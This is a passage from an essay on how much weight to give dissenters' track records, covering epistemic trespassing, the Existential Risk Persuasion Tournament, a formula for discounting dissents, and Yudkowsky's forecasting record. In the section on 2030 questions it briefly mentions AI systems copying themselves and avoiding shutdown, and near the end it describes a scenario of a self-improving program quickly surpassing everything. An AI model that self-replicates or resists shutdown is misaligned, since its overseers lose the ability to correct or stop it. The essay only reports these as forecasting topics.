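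He also points out that such a pattern might just reflect intelligence, education or practice with probabilities. It might also come entirely from people who are unusually bad at judging evidence. Someone with severe delusions is wrong about many things at once, which would produce a correlation without revealing anything about people who are right more often than average. In that case, an excellent record in one field would be a poor reason to trust someone in another, even though a terrible record would be a good reason to distrust them.

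Alexander's own data show only weak correlations. In a survey of LessWrong readers, good calibration correlated at 0.14 with IQ, 0.13 with belief in global warming and 0.06 with support for immigration. The correlation with belief in global warming accounts for less than 2% of the variation in that belief. Support for immigration also depends partly on values, so its correlation with calibration can't show that well-calibrated people are more often right about it.

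His best argument for transfer comes from an older essay, *Outside the Laboratory*, which imagines a shepherd who has learned to count sheep but can't count apples. Most people would suspect that he never understood counting. By the same reasoning, a scientist who thinks carefully only in the laboratory may never have understood why the scientific rules work.

### Epistemic trespassing

Real people can be like the shepherd. One study found that Brazilian children who sold corn and peanuts in the street could do the arithmetic for their sales, but couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses this and other research to argue that experts should lose confidence when they judge questions outside their field.

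He defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser is an expert in one field who judges questions in another without meeting that standard there. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical studies failed to support him, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

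Trespassing can be hard to avoid, because many questions need evidence from several fields. Ballantyne's example is free will, which philosophers once debated mostly among themselves but neuroscientists and psychologists now study too. He accepts people investigating such questions, but objects to confident answers from those who know they lack part of the relevant evidence or skill.

A trespasser could reply that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or that their own evidence is conclusive. Ballantyne thinks both are occasionally true but hard to establish. A more common reply is that the trespasser's skills carry over. Ballantyne objects that skills such as considering both sides of an issue are of little use to someone who doesn't know what the sides are. He also argues that people usually need a track record to know whether they are good at something, and a trespasser lacks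 one in the new field. If a classical pianist claimed to be able to play bebop like Oscar Peterson without having studied jazz, Ballantyne would ask to hear the pianist play.

However, most of his evidence concerns whether people apply what they have learned to a new task, whereas a listener wants to know whether the people who are best in one field also tend to be better than others in the next. Everyone could get worse outside their own field while the ranking stayed much the same. In one study he cites, historians and high school students tried to work out what happened at the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students. Some of their skill had carried over, but a contrarian usually claims to have done better than the specialists.

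Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, reply that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that trespassing is justified only if the trespasser also has a good sense of when and to whom to defer, which means taking the experts' opinions and the state of their debate very seriously. A dissenter's record could provide some evidence of this sense if it included the times they looked into a question and decided the experts were right, but few people keep track of those.

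### How a novice can check a record

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers their arguments, credentials and biases, and how many other experts agree with them, but thinks their track records may be the best evidence.

A layperson who could mark an expert's past answers would seem not to need the expert. Goldman answers that a question can be hard at one time and easy later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly answers such questions correctly in advance, a novice can infer that the person has special knowledge. The inference is stronger when there were many possible answers. A doctor who finds the one drug in thousands that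 works is unlikely to have guessed, but someone who only says that the experts are wrong will sometimes be right by luck.

Goldman allows a novice to infer expertise only in the field where the person was tested. He also says a novice can extend trust without assuming that skill carries over, by asking proven experts whom else to believe or by trusting people those experts have trained. This works only if the proven experts know enough to judge the people they recommend.

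People deciding what to do now can't wait until forecasts about 2100 become easy, so they look at how well forecasters have done over a year or two and hope that the skill carries over to the longer horizon.

### Measuring accuracy across topics

The obvious way to test whether skill carries over between fields is to give the same people questions in two fields and correlate their scores. This takes many questions, because luck has to average out in both fields, and tournaments often combine topics into one score instead. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), for example, had each participant in its first study forecast 15 questions on economics, politics, popular entertainment and other topics, and averaged their accuracy into a single score. Even with only three topics, each person would have had about five questions per topic, far too few to measure how skill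 in one relates to skill in another.

Mellers and her colleagues, quoted by Aldous, said that superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions and many topics, but these were mostly topics in world affairs. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the language of people forecasting geopolitics with that of financial analysts. In both groups, the more accurate forecasts referred more often to past events and used more nouns. This suggests that some habits help in both fields, but it can't show that a person who is good at one is good at the other, because the two groups were different people.

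In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reported on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts. Crowds' probability estimates generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This is evidence about how well calibrated crowds are, not about whether an individual can beat the consensus. But it suggests that a method can do well on average and worse where mistakes matter most.

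AI may make it easier to measure how well forecasting skill carries over between fields, because the same system can answer thousands of questions in every field, which no person could do. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that the next task is to learn how their success declines on other kinds of question. The results for AI systems won't necessarily apply to people.

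### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly to study whether forecasting skill carries over from one time horizon to another. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology answered questions about threats to humanity, along with dozens of questions about the nearer future. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

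The two groups differed in more than expertise. Commenters on the announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. The last row is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

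| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the experts had bet at the superforecasters' odds and reinvested their winnings each time, they would have multiplied their money by about 65. But AI improving faster than expected is an obvious common cause of all four results. Splitting the money equally between the four bets at the start would have multiplied it by only 2.9. This is a real success for the experts, but closer to one win than to four. It is also relative, since even they thought a gold medal by that date was very unlikely.

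The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, and it was a poor guide to how well they would forecast AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in which both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023.

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Someone who simply expected all technology to advance quickly would have looked insightful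 about AI but would have been too optimistic about climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public, who answered the same kinds of question, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters' general skill carried over to unfamiliar subjects, although they may also have worked harder than the public. As with the historians, that skill was enough to beat novices but not specialists.

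Individual participants didn't beat two very simple methods, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These methods did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend method. A forecaster can therefore build a good short-run record by expecting more of the same, but that approach doesn't help predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

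### What the missing correlation means

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations for AI and the other threats were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The scores are also noisy. In Aldous's simulations, even 100 questions often failed to show who was more accurate, and the XPT had only 38, some of them closely related. In the geopolitical tournament that Himmelstein and his co-authors studied, the correlation between people's accuracy in the two halves of a season was as low as 0.36. If the XPT scores were about that reliable, an observed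 correlation of 0.15 would mean a correlation of 0.15/√0.36 = 0.25 between worry and real short-run skill. The result makes a strong relationship between skill and worry unlikely, but not a modest one.

It also doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Suppose the right estimate for some catastrophe is 10%. Skilled forecasters all give estimates between 8% and 12%, while unskilled ones give estimates anywhere from 1% to 19%. Short-run accuracy would then be an excellent guide to whose estimate was nearly right. But it wouldn't correlate with whether a person's estimate was high or low, which is all that anyone can measure before 2100.

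The result undermines both the popular argument that people with better short-run records tend to worry about extinction and the popular argument that they tend not to.

One reason may be that the two sides expected much the same from the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers suspect that people indulge their existing beliefs more when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. A more charitable explanation is that someone who expects danger only from AI far more capable than today's would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. Under either explanation, an outcome that both sides thought equally likely has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't favour either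 side.

Participants who thought AI more dangerous also tended to think engineered diseases and nuclear war more dangerous. A general outlook seems to influence all these estimates. If that outlook is mistaken, the same people will be wrong about all three threats, so their estimates shouldn't count as three independent judgements.

Researchers have looked for substitutes for a track record that don't require waiting for outcomes, such as how well people predict one another's answers. In the XPT, the people who did this best gave lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about computers that could have experiences, found little connection between this ability and people's other views. Only four of about 50 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The better predictors did tend to expect faster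 growth once digital minds exist. But even someone who predicts their colleagues' answers perfectly can share all of those colleagues' mistakes.

### What the 2030 questions will add

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and covers topics including global temperature, public health emergencies, the use of nuclear weapons and the effects of AI on the economy. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. On a bet at the superforecasters' odds, the experts would multiply their money by nine if he says so and lose about 8% of it if he doesn't.

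More importantly, the same people will have one score for forecasts of up to three years and another for forecasts of about eight. Researchers will be able to correlate short-run accuracy with longer-run accuracy instead of with opinions. A high correlation would make it more reasonable to trust good short-run forecasters about 2050, when the institute plans another comparison, and perhaps about 2100.

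Events by 2030 are unlikely to settle the argument over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each group, they expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

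Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, but they differed far more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Neither date implies much about 2030. The institute leaves open how much a group's accurate forecasts for 2030 should increase trust in its estimate for 2100, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still described long horizons as an open problem in April 2026.

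### When opponents share the same win

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have one of the most impressive contrarian wins in modern science. They worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting huge numbers of connections, for years while most of their field preferred other methods. In 2012, a network that Hinton and two of his students built won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks soon became the field's main method. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

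Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all helped create modern AI, but Hinton and Bengio have warned that it could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. An admirer of any of them could say that he was right when the experts were wrong, so people should listen to him now. Suppose that someone with real insight into AI was 20 times as likely to back neural networks as someone without it. Having backed them then multiplies the odds that Hinton has such insight by 20, but it does the same for LeCun, so it gives no reason to trust one over the other.

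The fact that two of the three are worried adds little. If each had a 60% chance of being right about whether the danger is serious, and they had reached their views independently, the two-to-one majority would also have a 60% chance of being right (odds of 1.5 × 1.5 to 1.5), the same as any one of them alone. Goldman argues that a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable or have copied one another less. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have worked closely together for decades, so their views are unlikely to be independent. They are also only three of many experts.

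The win supports their judgement about how well neural networks learn. The institute's study of worried people and sceptics found that they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Being right about neural networks is relevant to the first two questions but provides hardly any evidence about society's response, a subject on which Ballantyne would consider all three men trespassers.

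A listener choosing between them by their records has to set aside the win they share and look at cases where they disagreed. If one predicted that AI would learn something within five years and another predicted that it wouldn't, the outcome after five years can be evidence for trusting one over the other.

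## How much weight the next dissent earns

Suppose a dissenter has a checked record in the same field as the next dispute, so there is no question of whether their skill transfers between fields. A listener still has to decide how far to move from the experts' probability towards the dissenter's. They can use the record to choose a point in between, since moving all the way would assume that the dissenter always disagrees by the right amount, and not moving at all would ignore whatever the dissenter knows.

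### A multiplier for past dissents

MacKay describes a method for forecasting football matches between teams that meet regularly. The forecaster starts from the historical frequency of a win, adjusts it for the current teams, and later works out how large the adjustments should have been. The same method works for dissent if the forecaster starts from the consensus instead of the historical frequency.

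For each past question, let *f* be the consensus probability and *ε* the dissenter's departure from it, so that the dissenter said *f* + *ε*. Let *X* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a listener had multiplied every departure by the same number *c*, the total Brier score would have been

Σ(*X* − *f* − *cε*)² = Σ(*X* − *f*)² − 2*c*Σ*ε*(*X* − *f*) + *c*²Σ*ε*².

The first term on the right is the consensus's own score. The second lowers the total, which is an improvement, if the departures tended to point towards what happened. The third is the penalty for departing at all. The total is lowest when

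*c* = Σ*ε*(*X* − *f*) / Σ*ε*².

A multiplier of 1 means the dissenter departed by the right amount, and 0 means a listener would have done best to ignore them. A negative multiplier means their departures tended to be in the wrong direction. MacKay advises a forecaster in that position to predict the historical frequency.

The earlier example of betting at the consensus odds had ten dissents at 30% against a consensus of 10%. Every departure is 0.2, so Σ*ε*² is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. If three of the events happen, Σ*ε*(*X* − *f*) is 3 × 0.2 × 0.9 − 7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4, and *c* is 1. On this record alone, the listener should accept the next 30% forecast in full. If two events happen, *c* is 0.5 and the listener should say 20%. If only one happens, *c* is 0 and the listener should stay with the experts' 10%.

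A dissenter beats the consensus on the Brier score only if *c* is above 0.5. If two events in ten happen, forecasts of 30% and 10% both average 0.17, while a forecast of 20% averages 0.16. A dissenter whose *c* is between 0 and 0.5 therefore has a worse record than the experts, but a listener who moved part of the way towards the dissenter's forecasts would have done better than the experts.

The multiplier also depends on how large each dissent was. Suppose someone says 60% on nine questions where the experts say 50%, and all nine events happen. They then say 90% where the experts say 5%, and the event doesn't happen. They have nine wins and one loss, but their multiplier is only about 0.5, because the one large mistake outweighs the nine small successes.

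### Allowing for luck

If the consensus of 10% is right, the multiplier from ten such dissents will average 0, with a standard error (its typical distance from that average) of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 10) / 0.2 = 0.47.

About a quarter of dissenters with no insight would get a multiplier of at least 0.5, and 7% would get at least 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 225 dissents. If the ten outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the error rises to about 1.1.

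A listener should therefore move the multiplier towards what is typical of dissenters. Say that their true multipliers average *m* with a standard deviation of *τ*, and that the standard error is *s*. The usual estimate is

*m* + (*c* − *m*) × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

The table uses made-up values of 0.1 for *m* and 0.3 for *τ*. The last column shows the probability a listener should give when the experts next say 10% and the dissenter says 30%.

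| Events out of ten | Multiplier from the record | After allowing for luck | Listener's next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.07 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 14% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | 17% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 20% |

Even if events happened exactly as often as the dissenter said, the listener should move only about a third of the way toward the dissenter's forecast. If dissenters vary twice as much, with *τ* at 0.6, the same record justifies a forecast of 23%. The adjustment may also be too small, because the standard error would be 0.72 rather than 0.47 if the dissenter's 30% were right.

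Public dissenters usually claim much more than 30%. If this one says 90% next time and the experts still say 10%, a multiplier of 0.36 gives 39%. That is well above the experts' 10%, but the dissent is still more likely to be wrong than right. The 39% estimate also assumes that the dissenter's large departures from the experts are as reliable as the small ones, which ten small ones can't show.

### Who has to check the outcomes

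The formula works only if *X* is the actual outcome. Dissenters who use their own opinions as *X* always get a multiplier of 1. Their opinion is *f* + *ε*, so *X* − *f* becomes *ε*, and the formula reduces to Σ*ε*² divided by itself.

Adam Elga makes the same point without algebra, using the example of two friends at a racetrack. He calls the mistake bootstrapping, and stresses that the friends can't find out who is better at judging races by comparing their own judgements, even if one of them is better.

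He proposes that people in a disagreement should be as confident that they are right as they would have been before considering the question, given the circumstances in which the disagreement arose. A checked record is an obvious source for that estimate. The circumstances can include how absurd the other person's answer looks. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably trust the smaller figure. A dissenter can likewise give extra weight to an argument that feels unusually strong, but only if that feeling has been a good guide before.

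Elga's answer is less demanding when a dispute belongs to a large cluster of related ones. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and have already disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of those questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as an equally good judge of this one. Elga accepts this because if Ann set aside all her related views, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgement. Ann's conclusion may be reasonable for her, but it gives an onlooker no reason to side with her. A dissenter could use the same reasoning to dismiss a whole profession after twenty related, unsettled disputes.

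People who defer to others still need an outside check. *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* (2021) discusses a mirror-image problem, in which two people with irrational opinions meet, compromise, and seem to become rational without learning anything about the subject.

When no outcome is available, *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests that dissenters publish their evidence and see whether experts change their minds. If the experts move less than the dissenter predicted, the evidence was probably weaker than it seemed, and the dissenter can remember this next time. Gregory Lewis also describes a bet, suggested by Pablo Stafforini, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert changes their mind, and the contrarian pays otherwise. Such bets measure persuasiveness rather than truth, and Wegener would probably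 have lost them for decades over continental drift, but at least someone other than the contrarian decides the result.

### Disagreeing with people who know more

Many dissenters admit that their opponents know the subject better. In *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade*, the philosopher Bryan Frances asks whether such dissenters can reasonably keep disagreeing. He defines a dissenter's superiors as people who know more about the topic, are more intelligent and have thought about it for longer. They are also at least as careful and no more biased, and they have already considered all the significant evidence the dissenter has. A renegade knows all this about them and still thinks they are wrong.

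In the extreme case, someone reaches a conclusion and then finds a poll in which 98 of 100 superiors reject it. Frances thinks this person should give up the belief, even if their reasoning was flawless. The poll is strong evidence that they have missed or failed to appreciate a powerful objection.

He allows for four possible exceptions. The superiors may admit that their whole case depends on an assumption they can't defend. The renegade may have about ten superiors on their side for every one against. The renegade may have used an extremely reliable method, such as careful long division on paper. Or they may simply think the superior made a mistake this time.

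Frances calls the last of these fragile, because it stops working once people think about applying it to all their disagreements. An average philosopher would have to believe that they had avoided one mistake after another that the best people in the field had made, which Frances calls "amazing luck." Anyone who cites a long list of dissents is already applying it to many disagreements, and needs some reason to think that the experts really do keep making mistakes.

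Frances says that superiors, as he defines them, need not be more reliable at reaching the truth. A dissenter could therefore fall short of the experts on every item in Frances's definition and still have been right more often, and a checked record could show this. His argument is hard to answer for a dissenter without a record, but much less of a problem for one with a high multiplier over many disputes.

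Taking sides in an expert dispute still means contradicting an expert. Frances notes that on almost any interesting philosophical question, he knows of two people better qualified than he is who disagree with each other, so he contradicts one of them whichever side he takes. He thinks people should withhold judgement in most such cases.

### What Lewis and Yudkowsky would allow

Lewis starts from very low multipliers. When two equally good judges split the difference, each gives the other's departure a multiplier of 0.5. Someone who dissents from a hundred experts, and is only as good and as independent as each of them, should get about 0.01.

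A good record changes Lewis's advice surprisingly little. He thinks even a particularly successful contrarian should "bank on the consensus view" until further investigation shows that they are right.

That is good advice for choosing between two answers, but not for giving a probability. A contrarian whose 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time has a multiplier of 1, even though most of their dissents fail. If they repeated the experts' 10%, they would miss a good bet, since a $1 bet at the experts' odds returns $3 on average. Lewis advises losing some confidence in a consensus when a good contrarian attacks it, and the contrarian should do the same.

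Lewis's more useful suggestion is to keep two probabilities, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". The multiplier connects them. If a dissenter's own analysis says 30%, the experts say 10% and the multiplier is 0.5, the dissenter's considered view is 20%. Lewis thinks people should usually publish the first number, because if everybody published the second, anyone averaging them would count some opinions twice. The first is also the right number for calculating the multiplier, since the second already includes the experts' view.

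Yudkowsky's rules in *Living in an Inadequate World* depend on what a person is trying to do. He expects people to make zero to two major contributions in a lifetime, and he calls anyone who counts more than ten of their own a crackpot. He expects them to have many chances to pick a side between experts. About once a year, he also expects them to find a better solution to a problem of their own by combining what existing contrarians have got right, after a few weeks of research and a lot of testing.

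By these rules, nobody can have a useful record of major contributions, because two results provide very little evidence. People do pick sides often enough to build a useful record of it. Readers could test Hanson's doubt that they can pick sides well by writing down their own probability and the consensus each time, then calculating the multiplier after a few dozen outcomes.

Yudkowsky also advises people to "update hard" on each success or failure, since they can always correct an overreaction later. How hard they should update depends on how much people differ in ability, as the beta-binomial model showed, and they can correct an overreaction only if they are tested again. Someone who overreacts to a win will probably dissent again and find out, while someone who overreacts to a loss may stop dissenting. After losing his bet on the Higgs boson, Yudkowsky made no more bets of that kind,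 so he had no later results to tell him whether he had overcorrected.

His experiences with doctors led him to the more careful conclusion that he was sometimes better and sometimes worse than they were, and should check each time. He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke when she was having her first migraine. Another time, a dermatologist diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and prescribed a steroid cream, which didn't cure it. Eight years later he read that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered a stronger antifungal shampoo from Thailand, and largely got rid of it.

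This makes more sense than applying one multiplier to the whole of medicine. But a reader pointed out that doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on the patient to come back if that fails. Yudkowsky doesn't mention going back, so he may have beaten only the dermatologist's first guess.

### When the argument is enough

A dissenter with a conclusive argument doesn't need a track record. If someone finds an arithmetic error in a famous paper, anybody can check it, so the finder's past mistakes don't matter. Most arguments are harder to judge, so it matters how reliably the listener judges them.

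A dissenter's record matters most to people who can't judge the argument for themselves. Suppose that one dissent in ten is right, and that a listener finds 90% of the right ones convincing but also 30% of the wrong ones. A convincing argument then raises the probability that the dissent is right from 10% to 25%, and a record that multiplies the odds by 2.5 raises it to 45%. For a specialist who is also convinced by 90% of the right dissents but by only 1% of the wrong ones, the argument alone would raise the probability from 10% to 91%, and the same record would add only five points.

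Listeners can easily overestimate how well they judge arguments. Frances points out that when an argument feels sound to a listener, experts have felt the same way about arguments for the opposite conclusion. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must make employers dismiss their least productive workers. The argument sounds decisive, but a poll of 38 economists found them about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage reduces employment among low-skilled workers, and all of them surely knew the argument. A listener should find out whether the experts have already heard an argument before being impressed by it.

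### Acting without believing

People can sometimes act on a dissent without first believing it. Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a form of depression that returns each winter. Sitting in front of a light box for an hour a day hadn't helped, but a trip to sunny Chile had. According to *Inadequate Equilibria*, he then put up 130 bright LED bulbs in their home, for about $600. He had found no published study of the idea, but he didn't spend long worrying about whether that meant the idea was bad.

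The couple had considered having her spend the winters in South America. If a cure was worth $20,000 to them, a 3% chance of success was enough to justify the cost. If they had tried ten such ideas and only one had worked, the cure would still have been worth much more than they spent.

The lamps seemed to work. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. That pattern fits the theory, but she was a single patient who knew about the treatment, and people tend to try drastic remedies when their symptoms are at their worst and likely to improve anyway. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, but expected it to work often enough to be worth trying.

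Readers disagreed about a later trial of very bright light, announced in *Paper is published*. One thought it proved the book's whole point. Another thought the bright light had worked about as well as ordinary light boxes, though the six data points with the strongest light seemed to show a better average response. If the second reader is right, the lamps were still worth trying, but doctors who recommended light boxes were already offering a treatment that was about as effective.

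The book also mentions two experiments that failed. Yudkowsky spent weeks researching and months adjusting a homemade meal-replacement drink, but neither it nor an unconventional diet recommended by economics bloggers solved his weight problem. Along with the lamps and the shampoo, that makes two successes in four. This is an excellent rate for cheap experiments but very weak evidence that he knows better than doctors, especially since he chose which experiments to write about.

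Trying something becomes riskier when it means giving up what the experts recommend. Frances imagines a physician who must choose between two treatments for a patient whose life depends on the choice. The physician thinks treatment A is much better than treatment B, but 98% of a group of better physicians think the opposite. Frances thinks the physician can reasonably give B while remaining undecided about which is better. He doesn't object to philosophers basing their research on assumptions that their superiors reject, since they can explore an idea without believing it. Hanson similarly accepts that someone attempting a big advance may do well to assume that they are better than others, but only within that project.

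Monetary policy is more like the physician's choice, because a mistake can harm a whole country. Scott Sumner, whose arguments persuaded Yudkowsky about Japan, thinks economists should search for the truth independently of the consensus. But Sumner also says, in a passage Lewis quotes, that if economists like him became dictators, "we should implement the consensus view of optimal policy, not our own".

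## Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Yudkowsky's forecasts about AI matter far more than his view of Japan. In April 2022 he published an essay, usually called "Death with Dignity", in which he said that AI is almost certain to kill everyone. The essay contained no significant new arguments but caused a big reaction. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) takes this as a sign that many people defer to Yudkowsky's beliefs as well as weighing his reasons.

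That spring Yudkowsky also suggested that he was years ahead of the forecasters on Metaculus. The pseudonymous Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had no forecasting record that anyone could score. His predictions are scattered across old essays, a long debate and a few bets.

Even Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is unclear. Readers of Garfinkel's post had heard figures as high as 99.99%. One of them guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, because he tends to give the higher numbers assuming that no "miracles" happen.

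### Garfinkel's six examples

Garfinkel argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He supports this with six examples, two of which are predictions that clearly failed. Garfinkel's own estimate in 2022 was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage for this century.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team began designing a programming language for the project.

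Three more examples concern Yudkowsky's confidence. In a debate with Robin Hanson that began in 2008, he expected a small group with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough. In the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, although Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had large gaps, such as their reliance on very sudden progress. By 2016 he was relying on a theorem that agents with consistent preferences behave as if maximising a single quantity. Critics such as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the theorem implies little about how future AI systems will behave.

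The last complaint, that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these mistakes into account, is slightly unfair. He has disowned his early work, and he made fun of his 1999 forecasts in a dialogue he published in 2021. But in that dialogue he also objected to people who treat their own youthful errors as proof that nobody else can do better, and he didn't say what his own errors implied about his current forecasts.

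Only the nanotechnology and 2001 predictions belong in a record of wins and losses. No outcome has shown that 50% was too high an estimate in the early 2010s, and some researchers still accept the arguments that Garfinkel criticises. A critic who counts either as a loss is judging by his own opinion, like Elga's friend at the racetrack.

### How much two failures prove

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would give a better impression. In later comments he explained that he had been reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of worries about AI, and had formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. After "Death with Dignity" came out, Garfinkel wrote down the examples that first came to mind. He meant to present them as the central beliefs of each stage, but decided he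 couldn't defend that claim without much more work.

A selected list of failures has the same problem as a selected list of wins. Suppose a reliable forecaster's confident predictions fail 10% of the time and an unreliable forecaster's fail half the time. Suppose also that a critic mentions two failures whenever there are at least two to find.

| Confident predictions in total | Likelihood ratio for "unreliable" |
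|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1.6 |

Garfinkel looked for beliefs around which Yudkowsky had organised years of work. A person has only a few such beliefs, which leaves little room for selection, so Garfinkel's list is better evidence than most selected lists. However, both failures came from the same outlook within about two years, so they are closer to one failure than two. The 2001 forecast was also tentative, since the team called its dates a guess that depended on funding.

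Yudkowsky's defenders say it is unfair to judge him in his forties by what he wrote at 20. Garfinkel replies that 20 isn't all that young, and that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles the current one about AI, since both predict that a new technology will soon kill everyone. That resemblance is a good reason not to ignore the earlier forecast. But a failed forecast from 1999 is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement today than a similar failure from 2015 would be.

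The strongest reply is that Yudkowsky was early. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's post, called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground and said that most people without one have never made a big claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Jotto999's post, said that about a decade earlier their community typically thought human-level AI might be important but was 50 to 100 years away, while Yudkowsky thought it was extremely important and coming sooner.

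Yudkowsky has a real contrarian win on the importance of AI, but many people who now agree with him about that give a far lower chance of catastrophe than he does. If a field's estimate moves from 1% to 10% while one person's stays at 99%, the field has moved toward that person but still mostly disagrees with them.

### Scoring the debate with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson asked readers to imagine what it would take to convince an investor that a company called UberTool could dominate most industries because its tools improved one another so quickly. Yudkowsky thought something similar could happen with AI. A small team would find a few deep insights and write a program that could improve its own code, and within weeks or hours the program would be far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson expected many AI systems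 and their owners to improve together by trading what they had learned.

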